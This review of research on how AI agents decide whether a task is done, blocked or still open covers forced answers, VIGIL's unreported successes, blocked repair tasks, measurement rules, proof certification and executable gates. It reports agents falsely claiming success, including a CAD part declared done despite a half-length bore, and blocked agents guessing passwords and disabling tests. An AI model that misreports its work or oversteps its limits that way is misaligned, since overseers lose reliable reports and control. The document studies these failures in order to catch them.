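With the fuller prompt, the three smallest models mostly waited until their last action to answer when the tool was broken, but they did about as well as under the forcing rule, or better. The extra searches wasted actions but don't seem to have made the answers worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 did even better when the prompt also set a penalty for each search. It averaged 66% on 200 questions, compared with 61% under the forcing rule and 52% unaided, although some of the improvement came from fixes to how the harness parsed its replies.

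In a control run, the harness forced answers at random moments instead of after five useless results. Average success still rose by about 3.5 points for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4.5 and 6.4 points, respectively, under the real rule. More than half of the benefit for these two models therefore came from having to answer at all.

Forcing an answer can also come too early. When the tool started working after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. Continuing was the better decision in those runs, but the agent could not have known that from the five useless results.

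### Useless evidence and unreached goals

"Useless" describes a search result, not whether the model has completed its task, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask for a verdict on the task. A model can be right that a search was useless and also right that it has reached its goal. After five irrelevant paragraphs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right that its search had produced nothing, but it could still answer 40% of the questions correctly.

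The wording of the goal determines whether those 114 answers are missed successes. If the goal was to answer correctly, the agent could have reached it in all 114 runs. If it was to find an answer that the collection supports, the agent had not reached it in any of them, and "continue" or "blocked" was the right verdict. The success condition should therefore specify whether an answer from memory counts.

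Zhang and colleagues came closer to eliciting a goal verdict when they asked the three smallest models to estimate their chances of being right if they answered now or continued. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points in its runs, but it answered at 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points. The absence of a "goal reached" verdict is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would respond if asked directly. The estimates were also poor. With a broken tool, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chance of being right if it answered now, Llama-3.1-8B underestimated that chance, and Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of being right if it continued.

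Settings that have nothing to do with the evidence also change how often an agent answers. When its tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions with reasoning mode on and 11% with it off. With reasoning on, the model had still not learned to recognise a broken tool. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of the questions before seeing any genuine result. Its average success over four conditions still rose by 8 points, because many of its answers from memory were right. An auditor comparing the two modes would find far fewer missing verdicts with reasoning on, and could easily mistake this for better judgment of the evidence.

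### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Researchers can also interrupt a model that is reasoning without tools and demand an answer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, cut off reasoning after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and checked which answer option the model then rated most probable. If the model had already finished, they kept its own answer. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on 500 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question:

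| Reasoning allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| Until the model stops | 76.8% |

The first row is a baseline showing that the model can answer half of these questions before it writes any reasoning. In a larger set of runs on the same questions, the model had finished with a correct answer by 512 tokens in only 18.2% of runs. Counting forced answers in the unfinished runs raised the total to 59.7%, an increase of 41.5 percentage points. Given the baseline, most of these additional correct answers were probably available from the start, and the reasoning may have served to check them. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is very slow to notice when it is done.

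To test whether the reasoning mattered, Carlon and colleagues replaced it with reasoning of equal length about a different question. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b. Random tokens lowered accuracy by less, so misleading text must have caused part of that drop.

The same study compares finished and forced answers to the same question after the same amount of reasoning. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. The researchers let a model finish at low or medium effort, then cut off its high-effort reasoning at the same length. Answers from finished reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate across eight comparisons.

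A model at high effort takes longer to reach a conclusion, but its reasoning isn't necessarily worse. When both runs were still unfinished after 512 tokens, neither setting was clearly more accurate, and high effort could overtake the others when the model was allowed to finish. So low forced accuracy partway through a run is poor evidence that the run was going badly.

Finishing also made the models surer of wrong answers. The model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21–36% of the completed low- and medium-effort runs, depending on the comparison, and in 0.2–12% of the interrupted high-effort runs. Some of the confidence at the end of a run comes from having settled on an answer, so an auditor should be cautious about treating it as support for the verdict.

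### When the forced answer is blank

Some agents return nothing even when the answer is already in their context. In some search runs, Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passages into the conversation at the start and ended with the usual request for a final answer without tools. In 19 of the 51 such runs that the model Nemotron completed, it searched until the limit and then returned no text.

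Nemotron gave an answer that the scoring program could read in 26 of 51 runs, and 21 of those answers were correct. Forced accuracy in a broad sense is therefore 41% over all runs and 81% over the readable answers. If all 19 blanks had been correct, it would have been 78% over all runs. Accepting answers in bold type, which the program had rejected, raises the number correct from 21 to 25.

The higher figures are closer to what the model could do. When it received the same questions and passages without any search tools, it answered 93 of 104 correctly, or 89%. So it could probably have answered most of the questions it left blank.

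The other model in this experiment, Qwen3.5, hardly had the problem. When it had the decisive passages, it searched about half as often as in the other conditions, and 44 of its 46 readable answers were correct. Only one of its runs with those passages reached the limit without a readable answer. The researchers did not establish why Nemotron behaved differently. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the three smallest models answered 89–98% of the time when instructed to, but they had received at most seven short search results by then, whereas Nemotron had gone through up to 20 rounds.

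An auditor who gets many blanks can copy the question and the passages from the run into a new conversation without tools. A correct answer there shows that the record contained enough to answer the question, but not that the model noticed this during the run.

An agent can also have the right page in its search results and not open it. When Pagadala and colleagues placed the page with the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. In the other runs, a forced answer would often be wrong, and "not reached" would be a fair verdict.

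### Found, remembered or guessed

These experiments differ in which origins of a correct forced answer they can rule out.

| Experiment | Found during the run | Remembered from training | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken search tool, open questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Ruled out almost entirely, because the results came from other questions | Possible, and probably the main source | Not measured, but unlikely for most questions |
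| Broken search tool, claims to mark as supported or refuted (Zhang and colleagues) | Ruled out almost entirely | Possible | Measurable, because a guess is right half the time |
| Decisive passage supplied (Pagadala and colleagues) | Supported by a comparison with neutral passages | Unlikely, because the model had answered wrongly without evidence | Unlikely, because the questions are obscure and open-ended |
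| Interrupted reasoning (Carlon and colleagues) | Measurable as the gain over no reasoning | Included in the no-reasoning score | Measurable from the number of options |

On the claims, guessing can make forcing look much more useful than it is. With a broken tool, the forcing rule raised Llama-3.1-8B's success from 1% to 61%, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The usual correction for guessing, (0.61 − 0.5) / 0.5, suggests that it answered about 22% of the claims correctly without guessing. Qwen3-8B scored 66%, which corresponds to about 32%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49%, no better than chance. These estimates are slightly low because a few runs ended without a usable answer.

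Open questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing, although the set that Zhang and colleagues used includes some comparison and yes-or-no questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's 40% must therefore come mostly from memory. The researchers did not ask for an answer before the first search, so it isn't certain that the model could have produced those answers at the start. In one run, it recalled a relevant fact about a musician at its sixth step, while it was still searching. Reasoning about the question for several rounds may have helped it recall the fact.

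In Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, Nemotron's accuracy was 22 points higher with the decisive passages than with neutral ones, and Qwen3.5's was 51 points higher. This is the best evidence among these studies that a forced or final answer can depend on what is in the run, but it is indirect evidence about ordinary runs, in which the agent has to find the passage itself.

Without reasoning, the model answered 50.4% of the exam questions correctly. Each question had ten options, so about 5 of those percentage points can be attributed to guessing. The other 45 or so may include answers the model worked out without writing anything down, as well as answers it recalled. Reasoning added another 26 points.

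None of these experiments separates all three origins in the same runs. An auditor could separate them by collecting three answers to each question: one before any work, one from the forced run, and one from a copy of that run with the search results replaced by irrelevant text of the same length. If only the forced run gives the right answer, the model very probably found it during that run. Collecting each answer a few times would show how often guesses succeed.

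### Goals reached but not reported

VIGIL, the household benchmark by Chen and colleagues, shows missed successes without forcing the agent to answer. An agent scores only if it both reaches the required state and reports it correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 lost 33 of the 404 goals it reached because its report was missing or wrong. InternVL3.5-38B lost 225 of 399, including 201 where it never reported at all.

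Doubao seems to be much the better judge of its own work on these figures, but they leave out false successes, because a failed episode scores zero whatever the agent reports. The counts in Chen and colleagues' appendix let us fill in all four cells. The table covers the seven types of task in which the agent has to achieve something. It excludes the eighth type, in which the agent only has to report an object's state, such as whether it is open or closed.

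| 875 episodes | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, correct | 271 | 105 |
| Certified, wrong | 353 | 49 |
| Uncertified, correct | 15 | 186 |
| Uncertified, wrong | 236 | 535 |
| Base rate | 33% | 33% |
| Precision | 43% | 68% |
| Recall | 95% | 36% |

InternVL made few claims of success, but they were considerably more reliable than Doubao's. The calculation assumes that all the false success reports came from these seven types of task. If some came from other tasks, Doubao's precision still could not exceed 45%, and InternVL's would be above 68%. Which model is preferable depends on whether a false claim or a missing one does more harm.

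Chen and colleagues also rescored the recorded episodes as if every one had ended with a report of success. InternVL's score rose from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 18.9% to 28.9%. The other eight models in their main comparison scored lower. The researchers take the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 as confirmation that these models' reports were wrong rather than missing.

The fall can't support that conclusion. "Success" is never the right report when the question is whether something is open or closed, so the rescoring throws away every correct answer to those tasks. It can't lower the score on the other seven task types, because it doesn't penalize false reports of success. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 57 correct reports on the open-or-closed tasks and gained 6 episodes on the others, which accounts exactly for its drop from 21.1% to 16.0%. The model does have a problem with false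 reports, but the evidence is the 650 episodes in which it falsely claimed success.

The rescoring is more useful as a measure of missed successes. On the seven task types, always reporting success would have recovered 186 episodes for InternVL and 15 for Doubao, but it would also have reduced both models' precision to the base rate of 33%.

It is unclear why InternVL so often fails to report that it has reached a goal. In the simplest tasks, the agent has five steps to click on a visible object and then report success. InternVL clicked on the right object in 79% of these episodes, but it both did this and reported success in only 16%. Across all task types, its correct reports came an average of 1.4 steps after it reached the goal, so lateness alone does not explain the missing reports.

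The researchers tested two explanations. One was that InternVL was too cautious because the prompt warned agents not to claim success merely because things looked right. Without the warnings, it ran out of steps without a report in 68% of episodes, compared with 66% before. The other was that obstacles used up its steps, so Chen and colleagues told the agents when an object was too far away or a path was blocked. Doubao then reached 12 points more goals and reported nearly all of them, while InternVL reached no more than before and its score rose by only 1.5 points. The second test is less conclusive because InternVL still ran into obstacles about seven times per episode, more often than most models did without any help.

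An inability to see or to act doesn't explain the problem. Qwen3-VL-32B had a similar one. Its ordinary version lost 20 points through missing and wrong reports, while the version that reasons first lost 4, even though it reached fewer goals.

Forcing a report would narrow down the explanations for a missing verdict. Once the lamp is on, the harness could remove every action except reporting. If the agent then reported success, it had recognised the outcome but failed to act on it, whereas a report of failure would mean it had not recognised the outcome. The harness would also have to force reports in some episodes while the lamp is still off, because otherwise an agent that always reports success when forced would appear to judge every outcome correctly.

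### When the right verdict is "blocked"

In some runs the agent cannot reach the goal, so there is no correct answer to recover and the missing verdict is "blocked". *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took software repair tasks that agents could solve and added obstacles, such as read-only source files. For each obstacle, it defined in advance what an agent must have seen to know that it needs outside help. With read-only files, the agent must have had an edit refused and then either checked who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. A program located the step at which each run met that standard.

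Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps. When the obstacle required outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs continued to the limit. The agents could have stopped honestly at any time by submitting their work and marking it unverified.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a human, along with instructions on when to use it:

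| | Without the hand-off tool | With the hand-off tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling tests, and all the ones the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence for a verdict. So failing to give a "blocked" verdict can lead to worse harm than a wasted budget.

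The tool changed what agents did after diagnosing the obstacle, but they did not diagnose it any sooner. This suggests that many of them could recognise the situation but had not treated stopping as an option. That inference is weaker than it would be in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the models stated their own judgments. Here an outside rule determined when the evidence was sufficient, and an agent may have seen every relevant error message without drawing the conclusion. The tool and its instructions were also introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown.

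The effect varied widely by model. The share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and by 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that had also kept using a broken search tool. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, even without the hand-off tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely reached it either, but it used the hand-off tool in only 20% of the runs that needed it and usually submitted its work as unverified.

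When agents were more willing to stop, they also gave some wrong "blocked" verdicts. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over the task with no repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Forced finalisation cannot reveal these mistakes because the agent hasn't done the work yet. To find them, the auditor has to let a copy of the run continue.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tried reminding the agent of what it had already seen. On 102 other repair tasks, their harness scanned Qwen3-Coder-30B's tool output for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a failed attempt to change permissions. When a pattern appeared, the harness prompted the model to review what work was still possible and offered a partly completed hand-off form. With these reminders, the model asked for help in 42.5% of the blocked runs, up from 16.3%. A script removed the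 obstacle whenever the model asked for help, and the share of tasks the model went on to repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its success rate hardly changed on tasks without an obstacle.

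## Making verdicts more accurate, and the cost in coverage

Asking a model to look for bugs, or rewarding it for accurate confidence, has done little to help it tell good attempts at a task from bad ones. Larger gains have come from having the harness accept a "goal reached" verdict only with a measurement of the result, a proof that other model calls have checked, evidence for each part of the goal, or a program that runs and passes. Most of these requirements leave more runs uncertified, including some that contain correct work.

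### Measuring before claiming

Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether agents make better claims about CAD parts when they must first see the parts' measurements. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted 13 tasks three times in each of three set-ups, giving 156 attempts per set-up.

In the single-attempt set-up, the agent wrote its code once and could add "DONE" if it was confident the part met the specification. In the measuring set-up, the harness ran the code and returned the part's dimensions, volume and cylindrical features, and the agent had up to four turns to revise. If "DONE" came with new code, the harness rejected it with an instruction to review the measurements of the resulting part first. In the checker set-up, one model filled the roles of planner, coder and checker, and the checker compared the measurements with the specification and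 gave the verdict.

The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Single attempt | Measure, then claim | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, correct | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Certified, wrong | 55 | 5 | 4 |
| Uncertified, correct | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Uncertified, wrong | 1 | 30 | 56 |
| Base rate | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Precision | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Coverage | 98% | 81% | 57% |

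With a single attempt, the agents claimed completion 98% of the time, and their precision was the same as their success rate, so the claims did not help identify correct parts. In 33 of the 55 false successes, the code did not produce a valid solid, which anyone who ran it would have noticed. Excluding those 33 claims, precision was 82%. The other 22 parts looked finished but failed at least one check.

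The measuring rule raised precision by 32 points. About 13 of those points came from better work, since the agents could correct their parts, and the rest came from better verdicts. Coverage fell by 17 points, but all 30 uncertified attempts were wrong, so the rule excluded no correct parts. Running out of turns does not explain why these attempts went uncertified, because an agent that reached the limit got one more turn, with the measurements of its final code, in which it could still claim completion.

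The improvement in verdicts came entirely from the two weaker models, Haiku and DeepSeek. Of the 25 attempts Haiku certified, 24 were correct (96%), against a base rate of 62%. Of the 23 DeepSeek certified, 21 were correct (91%), against a base rate of 54%. Sonnet and Qwen each certified all 39 of their attempts, of which 39 and 37 respectively were correct, so their precision equalled their base rates.

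To separate the effect of the rule from that of the feedback, the researchers repeated the measuring set-up with identical feedback but accepted a "DONE" that came with new code. Precision was 68% and the success rate 64%, about the same as with a single attempt. The difference in precision (68% against 96%) is far too large to be chance, but the difference in the number of wrong parts that looked finished (14 against 5) is less certain (*p* = 0.056). The repeat runs for two of the four models also took place three months later, one of them through a different provider.

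The measurements may still have mattered despite this result. Under the looser rule, an agent could finish before it saw any measurements of its final part, so making feedback available was not enough. The stricter rule also gave agents a second look at their work. The size of that effect is unknown because the study had no condition that prompted a second look without supplying measurements.

Three of the five remaining false successes were the L-bracket with the ambiguous specification, and the engineer who audited the grader considered a fourth part correct. The fifth was a bushing whose bore stopped 15 mm into a 30 mm part. DeepSeek received that measurement, noted in its reply that the bore was half the required length, and still declared the part done with a confidence of 0.60. Even when a measuring rule gives the agent the evidence it needs, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion.

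Measuring used about 2,800 input and 1,500 output tokens per attempt, compared with 200 and 700 for a single attempt. The separate checker used about as many tokens as measuring and reached the same precision. However, it held back 11 correct parts, and the agents solved no more tasks than with a single attempt. In 53 of its 60 failures, the coder never produced a valid solid. It received the checker's comments rather than the raw measurements, which may have made its code harder to fix.

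### Certifying answers with a checked proof

Many answers have no dimensions to measure. *Theoria* instead has a model rewrite the solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. If a step divides by *x*, for example, an earlier state must contain the fact that *x* is not zero. Separate model calls check each step, and the program does not certify the answer if no version passes after a limited number of repairs.

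Under strict matching, 96 of the 105 exam answers that *Theoria* certified were correct (91.4%). Of the 80 answers it declined, 46 were right and 34 (42.5%) were wrong. When the researchers separately graded the solving model's answers, only 22 of its answers to those 80 problems were wrong. That model was right on 84% of all 185 problems, so certification raised precision by about 8 points but left 43% of the problems without a certified answer.

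A much simpler method did as well. Claude Opus read each whole answer and gave it a confidence score, and 97 of the 105 highest-scoring answers were correct. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, 98 were correct. Checking individual steps did help with errors that the researchers had planted in 95 proofs. Step-by-step judges caught 90 of the errors, while a judge reading the whole proof caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, of which the step-by-step judges caught 29 out of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. Such errors may be less common in a strong model's answers to exam questions.

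Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran the same architecture with smaller, open-weight models. They used 100 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ran each three times. The solver's first answers were correct in 56.3% of attempts. The program certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were correct.

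The 31-point gain came from selection. About 169 of the 300 first answers were correct, but the program certified only 92 correct answers. The gain was also larger than with stronger models, partly because there were more wrong answers to remove. On an easier set of mathematics problems, where 96.7% of first answers were correct, precision rose by less than 2 points and coverage fell by 13 points.

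Gupta and colleagues compared verification with voting, in which the solver answered each question eight times and an answer was accepted only if all eight agreed. Voting used roughly as many output tokens as verification and far fewer input tokens. Like verification, it answered 35% of the questions, and its precision was 82.9%. The 4.8-point difference in precision between the two methods has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the data don't establish which is more accurate.

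Much of the lost coverage came from faults in the program. Of the 300 GPQA attempts, 105 ended in certification, 83 in a recorded decline and 112 in an execution error, usually because a model call got stuck in a loop. A decline could also be recorded without a judge having rejected the argument. In a separate test, 67 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge, mostly because the model had written the proof in an invalid form. Replacing only the model that writes the proofs raised coverage from 14.5% to 30%, while precision rose from 81% to 90%. Some of the lost coverage may therefore be recoverable without loosening the verifier.

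The program can also accept a step by adding a standard convention as an assumption. Precision was 96.3% for the 54 answers certified without such assumptions and 78.4% for the 51 that needed them. Refusing all assumptions would have cut coverage from 35% to 18%.

A certified answer can still come with a bad proof. Stronger models that read the certified proofs without the answer key accepted only 61–68% of them, although 87.6% of the answers were correct. These models saw a shortened version of each proof and may have made mistakes. Until people or a formal proof checker review a sample, the certificates are better evidence for the answers than for the reasoning.

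### Evidence for every requirement

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar idea to search. A question such as "Which of these two films came out first?" requires two release dates, and an agent that has found only one may still answer. Zhang's system, CERTIFY, uses a model to split the question into requirements, then searches for each one separately. Another model call checks whether a passage states the required fact. The system answers only if accepted passages support every requirement the answer depends on. Otherwise, it declines and names what is missing.

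The evidence is guaranteed to support the answer if the list of requirements is right and every accepted passage states the fact it was matched to. The passages themselves could still be wrong.

Zhang tested CERTIFY on two sets of questions whose answers each require several facts, then deleted a necessary fact from the search collection to see whether the system would still answer. The table compares CERTIFY with Search-R1, the small model trained to search.

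| | CERTIFY, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Search-R1, 2WikiMultiHopQA | CERTIFY, MuSiQue | Search-R1, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 85% | 97% | 41% | 91% |
| Correct when answered | 85.8% | 72.1% | 74.5% | 51.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 73.0% | 70.2% | 30.8% | 47.2% |
| Answered after a necessary fact was gone | 8.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% | 81.5% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the higher precision did not reduce the overall number of correct answers. On MuSiQue, CERTIFY gave about a third fewer correct answers than Search-R1. One reason is that CERTIFY checks whether a passage is about the right person or thing, often by using the page's title, and MuSiQue's facts often appear on pages with other titles.

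CERTIFY needed 17 to 22 model calls per question, compared with 4 for Search-R1. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether Search-R1's evidence was sufficient, the two together decided between answering and declining about as accurately as CERTIFY. CERTIFY's main advantage over such a judge is that it can identify what is missing. In the cases where this could be checked, it identified the deleted requirement 87.6% of the time.

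The remaining errors mostly come from passages matched to the wrong requirement, often because they describe someone with a similar name. These mistakes are more common in larger collections. With 21 million Wikipedia passages and the smaller of two models, CERTIFY made the right decision on 50.0% of MuSiQue cases, the same as a system that always declined, since half the cases were unanswerable.

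*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) requires a certificate that ties every value in a tool-using agent's final answer to a recorded tool result. A program checks that the tool call succeeded and concerned the right entity and date, then repeats any calculation. If a check fails, the program gives the reason and the agent keeps working.

Liu started 66 runs with necessary evidence missing and 66 with complete evidence. Under the certificate rule, none of the runs with missing evidence stopped too early, and 97 of all 132 runs ended in properly supported completions. Under an existing stopping controller, 40 of the runs with missing evidence stopped too early, and there were 92 supported completions overall. With a language model that read the whole record, 18 stopped too early, and there were 64 supported completions.

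The certificate rule did not reduce coverage, because a rejected claim sent the agent back to work. This added about one turn and 4,700 tokens per run. But the tasks were synthetic, and most of the planted faults were kinds the program was designed to check. In ordinary use, somebody has to list each task's requirements, and the rule does not protect against omissions from that list. More general certificates can be slow. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports tens of minutes to certify one command-line run, compared with a few seconds for each comparison by a language-model judge.

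### Executable gates

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) removes the model's judgement from the final verdict. At the start, a model divides the goal into steps and writes an executable check, or gate, for each one. The harness runs the gates and declares the goal reached only after every gate on the path has passed. Deng proves that a false success is impossible under three assumptions. Let *G* mean that the goal is reached, and let *g<sub>s</sub>* be the condition that the gate for step *s* is supposed to test.

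- **Gate soundness:** if the check for step *s* passes, *g<sub>s</sub>* is true.
- **Floor enforcement:** the harness can declare success only if every check on the path has actually run and passed.
- **Plan coverage:** if all the conditions on the path are true, the goal is reached, or (*g*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *g*<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ *g<sub>n</sub>*) ⇒ *G*.

The proof uses each assumption once. If the harness declares success, floor enforcement implies that every check passed. Gate soundness then implies that every condition *g<sub>s</sub>* is true, and plan coverage implies that *G* is true. A gate that wrongly fails can't produce a false success, but it can leave finished work uncertified.

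The weak point is plan coverage, because a model writes the plan. One goal in Deng's tests asked for a program, hello.py, with a passing test in test_hello.py. A weak model instead planned a file named hellopy.py, with gates to check that this file existed, was executable and ran. The gates were sound and the harness enforced them, but they did not cover the goal. All three passed, so the harness declared success even though neither hello.py nor its test existed.

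Deng added a step that audits the plan before work begins. A short script checks whether the plan mentions the filenames, tests and safety conditions in the goal, and then a language model compares the plan with the goal. This can catch an omission like the one above, but matching words does not prove that the gates cover the goal.

The main experiment compared Goal-Autopilot with StateFlow and Reflexion on the same 1,050 combinations of task, model and random seed. Like Goal-Autopilot, StateFlow works through a series of states, but it doesn't require a gate to pass before it declares success. Reflexion has the model review its own attempts.

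| | Goal-Autopilot | StateFlow | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, correct | 80 | 293 | 92 |
| Certified, wrong | 10 | 263 | 85 |
| Uncertified, correct | 32 | 6 | 199 |
| Uncertified, wrong | 928 | 488 | 674 |
| Precision | 89% | 53% | 52% |
| Coverage | 9% | 53% | 17% |

Deng's table gives 85 correct certified runs for Goal-Autopilot, but the four counts would then add up to 1,055. The percentages reported for the separate task sets imply 80, which would make the total 1,050.

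Deng emphasises that false successes fell from 25% of all runs with StateFlow to 0.95% with Goal-Autopilot, but a system that never certified a run would have no false successes at all. Goal-Autopilot's plan audit ended 866 of its runs before the agent did any work, so the comparison with StateFlow is weak evidence about the gates themselves. On 750 runs that required fixes to real software, Goal-Autopilot certified only five, all wrongly. It did better on 300 runs of small programming tasks, where it certified 85 (28% coverage), 80 of them correctly.

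A harness can sometimes check the system's state to determine whether the goal has been reached. In a replay of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues found that this method ended 164 of 336 runs correctly, compared with 114 when the harness relied on the model's progress tag. It works only for goals that a program can recognise as reached, which excludes many goals.

A gate can also refuse impossible tasks before work starts. The computer-use pipeline that Kumar and colleagues studied refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and never refused a possible one. Together, the 20 refusals cost less than one average task. The seven impossible tasks it missed each cost 2.8 times the average and ended in a false success. Catching those seven would have raised the pipeline's precision only from 80.7% to 82.4%, because its other 57 false successes were on possible tasks.

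### Choosing by the cost of each error

Whether higher precision justifies lower coverage depends on how much harm the errors do. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the harm of an error against the harm of declining to decide.

Let *L* be the cost of a false success and *h* the cost of having a person take over an uncertified run. A missed success wastes all of *h*, because the work was already right. As with a penalty for wrong answers, accepting a run is worthwhile only if its probability *p* of being correct is high enough:

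*p* > 1 − *h* / *L*.

If a false success costs seven times as much as a takeover, the operator should accept runs that are more than 86% likely to be correct. To compare whole methods, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Estimate *L* and *h* in the same unit, such as hours of work.
2. Run every method on the same tasks, and count crashed or stalled runs as uncertified.
3. For each method, calculate *L* × (false successes) + *h* × (uncertified runs), and add the cost of running it.
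4. Force answers in the uncertified runs. The number of missed successes times *h* is the most that better verdicts could save on takeovers.
5. Choose the cheapest method, and check by resampling the tasks whether its advantage could be chance.

In the CAD experiment, the total loss is 5*L* + 30*h* for measuring before claiming success and 55*L* + 3*h* for a single attempt, where *L* is the loss from a false success and *h* is the loss from a takeover. Ignoring tokens, measuring is better whenever a false success is more than about half as bad as a takeover. The separate checker's total loss is 4*L* + 67*h*, so it is better than measuring only if a false success is more than 37 times as bad as a takeover. Even then, its advantage comes from one fewer false success, a difference of a single part.

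The choice is closer for the 185 exam answers in *Theoria*. In one test, Claude Opus could abstain when unsure, and it certified 148 answers, 134 of them correct. The researchers also combined the verdicts of the step-by-step program and the two whole-answer judges. Requiring at least two to agree gave 102 correct answers out of 109, and requiring all three gave 65 out of 67. The table shows the total time in hours if each takeover takes one hour.

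| | False successes | Uncertified | *L* = 2 hours | *L* = 4 hours | *L* = 7 hours | *L* = 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 30 | 0 | **60** | 120 | 210 | 600 |
| One judge that may abstain | 14 | 37 | 65 | **93** | 135 | 317 |
| Step-by-step program | 9 | 80 | 98 | 116 | 143 | 260 |
| Two of three agree | 7 | 76 | 90 | 104 | **125** | 216 |
| All three agree | 2 | 118 | 122 | 126 | 132 | **158** |

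The best method depends on how much time a false success wastes. If it wastes only two hours, checking isn't worth the lost coverage. If it wastes 20, it is worth declining almost two-thirds of the answers to avoid nearly all the errors. The step-by-step program alone never wastes the least time, although its written proofs may have a value that the table leaves out. Including running costs would also make the combined methods less attractive, because they need all three verdicts.

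In choosing a method, the accuracy of the extra answers that a looser one accepts matters more than its overall precision. The judge that may abstain certifies 43 more answers than the step-by-step program, including 38 more correct ones. At *L* = 7, extra answers that are 88% correct are worth accepting. But these differences depend on only a handful of errors, so an operator whose *L* is near a value where the better method changes should test more questions first.

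### Repeating the audit

The method that wins a comparison usually looks better than it is. Suppose five methods have a true precision of 90%, and the auditor checks 100 certified runs of each, on separate tasks. On average, the best of the five will look about 93.5% precise by chance alone. The same problem arises when someone picks a confidence cutoff. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as answering as many questions as possible while keeping errors within a limit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a cutoff chosen on a limited set of graded runs as a separate statistical question. The auditor should therefore measure the chosen method again on tasks not used to choose it.

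A new audit is also necessary after any change to the model, prompts, tools or harness. In the CAD study, one change to the rule for accepting a claim raised precision from 68% to 96%. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, two other prompts for their judges gave precisions 7 to 11 points lower than the original prompt, although the intervals were wide. But precision also ranged from 68% to 83% across four runs of one unchanged configuration, so a small repeat audit isn't enough to distinguish a real decline from ordinary variation.

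Old tasks remain useful for checking that a known fault has not returned, but precision measured on them is too high once developers have used them to fix the system. The script in Deng's plan audit, for example, caught all three false successes that prompted its creation. Only new goals, with requirements its rules were not written to cover, can show how often such a script misses an omission.
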